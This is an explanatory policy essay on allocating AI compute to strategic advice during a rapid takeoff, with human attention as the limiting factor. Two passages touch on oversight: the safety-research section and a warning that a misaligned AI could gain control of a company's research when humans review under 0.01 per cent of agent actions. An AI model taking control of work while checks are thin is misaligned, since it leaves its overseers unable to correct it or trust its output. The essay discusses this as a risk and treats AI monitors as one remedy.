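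Tools differ in which limit they reach first. AI forecasts are probably now accurate enough that lack of use is a bigger problem than quality. For advice about values or concepts, developers may have to rely on people to judge which answers are good. Forethought points out that this judgement becomes relatively more expensive as AI does more of the other work. In that case the limit is again human attention, but from the people who train the tool.

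Where the main obstacle is getting people to use AI tools, Forethought wants them to start with early versions, even if those aren't very good. Users would become familiar with the tools and report problems, and their demand would encourage further development. Forethought's *Design sketches* adds that a tool may benefit an organisation as a whole but still go unused unless a person or group inside it has a reason to risk their reputation on it. Finding that person or group can take months, however fast the AI is.

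Cotra is especially worried about governments, where small rules make adopting AI harder than in industry. She fears that companies will have "fast cars" while their regulators have "horses and buggies".

Limited attention is another reason to start early. If learning how to use a tool and when to distrust it takes an official 20 hours, it uses more than two weeks of the time available for strategic questions. The official can spare that time in a quiet year but perhaps not in a twelve-month takeoff. If the tool then saves half an hour a day, the official recovers the 20 hours in 40 days.

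There is also a case for waiting. Today's tools may be obsolete by the time a takeoff begins, and officials would then have spent some of the 20 hours learning a product that no longer exists. Forethought itself says that some work is better left until AI can do it cheaply, and that certain tools may have to be quite good before many people want them. An official who has a bad experience with an early version may refuse to try the next one. It therefore makes sense to begin with forecasting tools, because their mistakes are easiest to see.

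### Technical research also waits for people

The attention argument compares analysis with other uses of AI labour, and it is easy to make the others look better than they are. A memo that waits for a minister looks wasteful beside an AI researcher who never stops. But AI researchers stop a great deal. Pistillo and colleagues quote Anthropic as saying that sessions with its AI, Claude, are idle about 80 per cent of the time because they are waiting for a person. (An idle session produces no text and so probably uses little compute. The figure measures delay more than waste.)

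Research also has its own limits. An AI system can propose an experiment in seconds, but running it takes chips and time. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) notes that compute for experiments may be a strong complement to research labour, in which case adding AI researchers without adding chips for their experiments would achieve little. Cotra argues that parallel work is limited too. If a hard theoretical problem takes four insights, each depending on the one before, a hundred AI systems can all search for the first, but none can start on the fourth until somebody has found the third.

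Safety research comes closest to having the same problem as strategic advice. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute point out that nobody can safely release a powerful AI system to see whether it does serious harm. Researchers have to test weaker or safer substitutes and judge what the results imply. They must also combine many results that may share the same hidden error. Bowkis and colleagues argue that people are systematically bad at such judgements, and that more AI-written research could make the shared errors harder to spot. A company's safety committee may therefore get no more use from ten times as many safety papers than a minister gets from ten times as many memos.

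Capability research depends less on human judgement, because a benchmark can show whether a new model is better. The companies are also taking people out of the process. By Anthropic's measure, AI led 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Pistillo and colleagues estimate that people review less than 0.01 per cent of what agents do inside the leading companies. The need for human attention will probably delay research less and less, but parliamentary decisions will still require a vote.

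However, part of this advantage comes from skipping the checks. Pistillo and colleagues warn that a company which hands execution, review and decisions over to AI could give a misaligned system control of its research without knowing it. In a fair comparison, people would check the research too if they must check strategic advice before anyone relies on it. If AI monitors can check the research instead, they could also check much of the advice, and the shortage of attention would be less severe than it looks.

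Finding and fixing software flaws can probably use the most compute before human attention runs out, because a computer can test whether a patch works. But people still have to install the patch, such as the operators of a power grid.

### What would justify 4 per cent

People who think analysis already gets too much compute have to name a better use and show that the next AI-hour would do more good there, even after counting the time that use also spends waiting for humans and experiments. This is hard to show for the first 0.1 per cent of compute, which would give each of a hundred powerful people the equivalent of three good advisers. They would also have to consider the value of tools, cross-checks and monitors as well as memos.

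Going from 0.4 to 4 per cent is harder to justify. The increase would take another 3,750 of the company's AI workers, who could be patching software or testing defences against a pandemic. Their analysis would have to make the same hundred hours of human attention more useful, by enough to outweigh the work they would otherwise have done. General evidence that AI advice is good would not be enough, because 0.4 per cent might already provide nearly all of the benefit.

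A developer and a government could test part of this now. Officials would use briefs of equal length to make forecasts and choices on questions that resolve within a few months, without knowing whether an AI system had spent 10, 100 or 1,000 hours on each brief. If they did no better with the 1,000-hour briefs than with the 100-hour ones, the developer could stop at 100 hours for questions of that kind and repeat the test when a better model arrived. Cotra's 100,000 AI workers could prepare 200 of the 1,000-hour briefs in two hours, but reading them would take 200 hours of officials' time.
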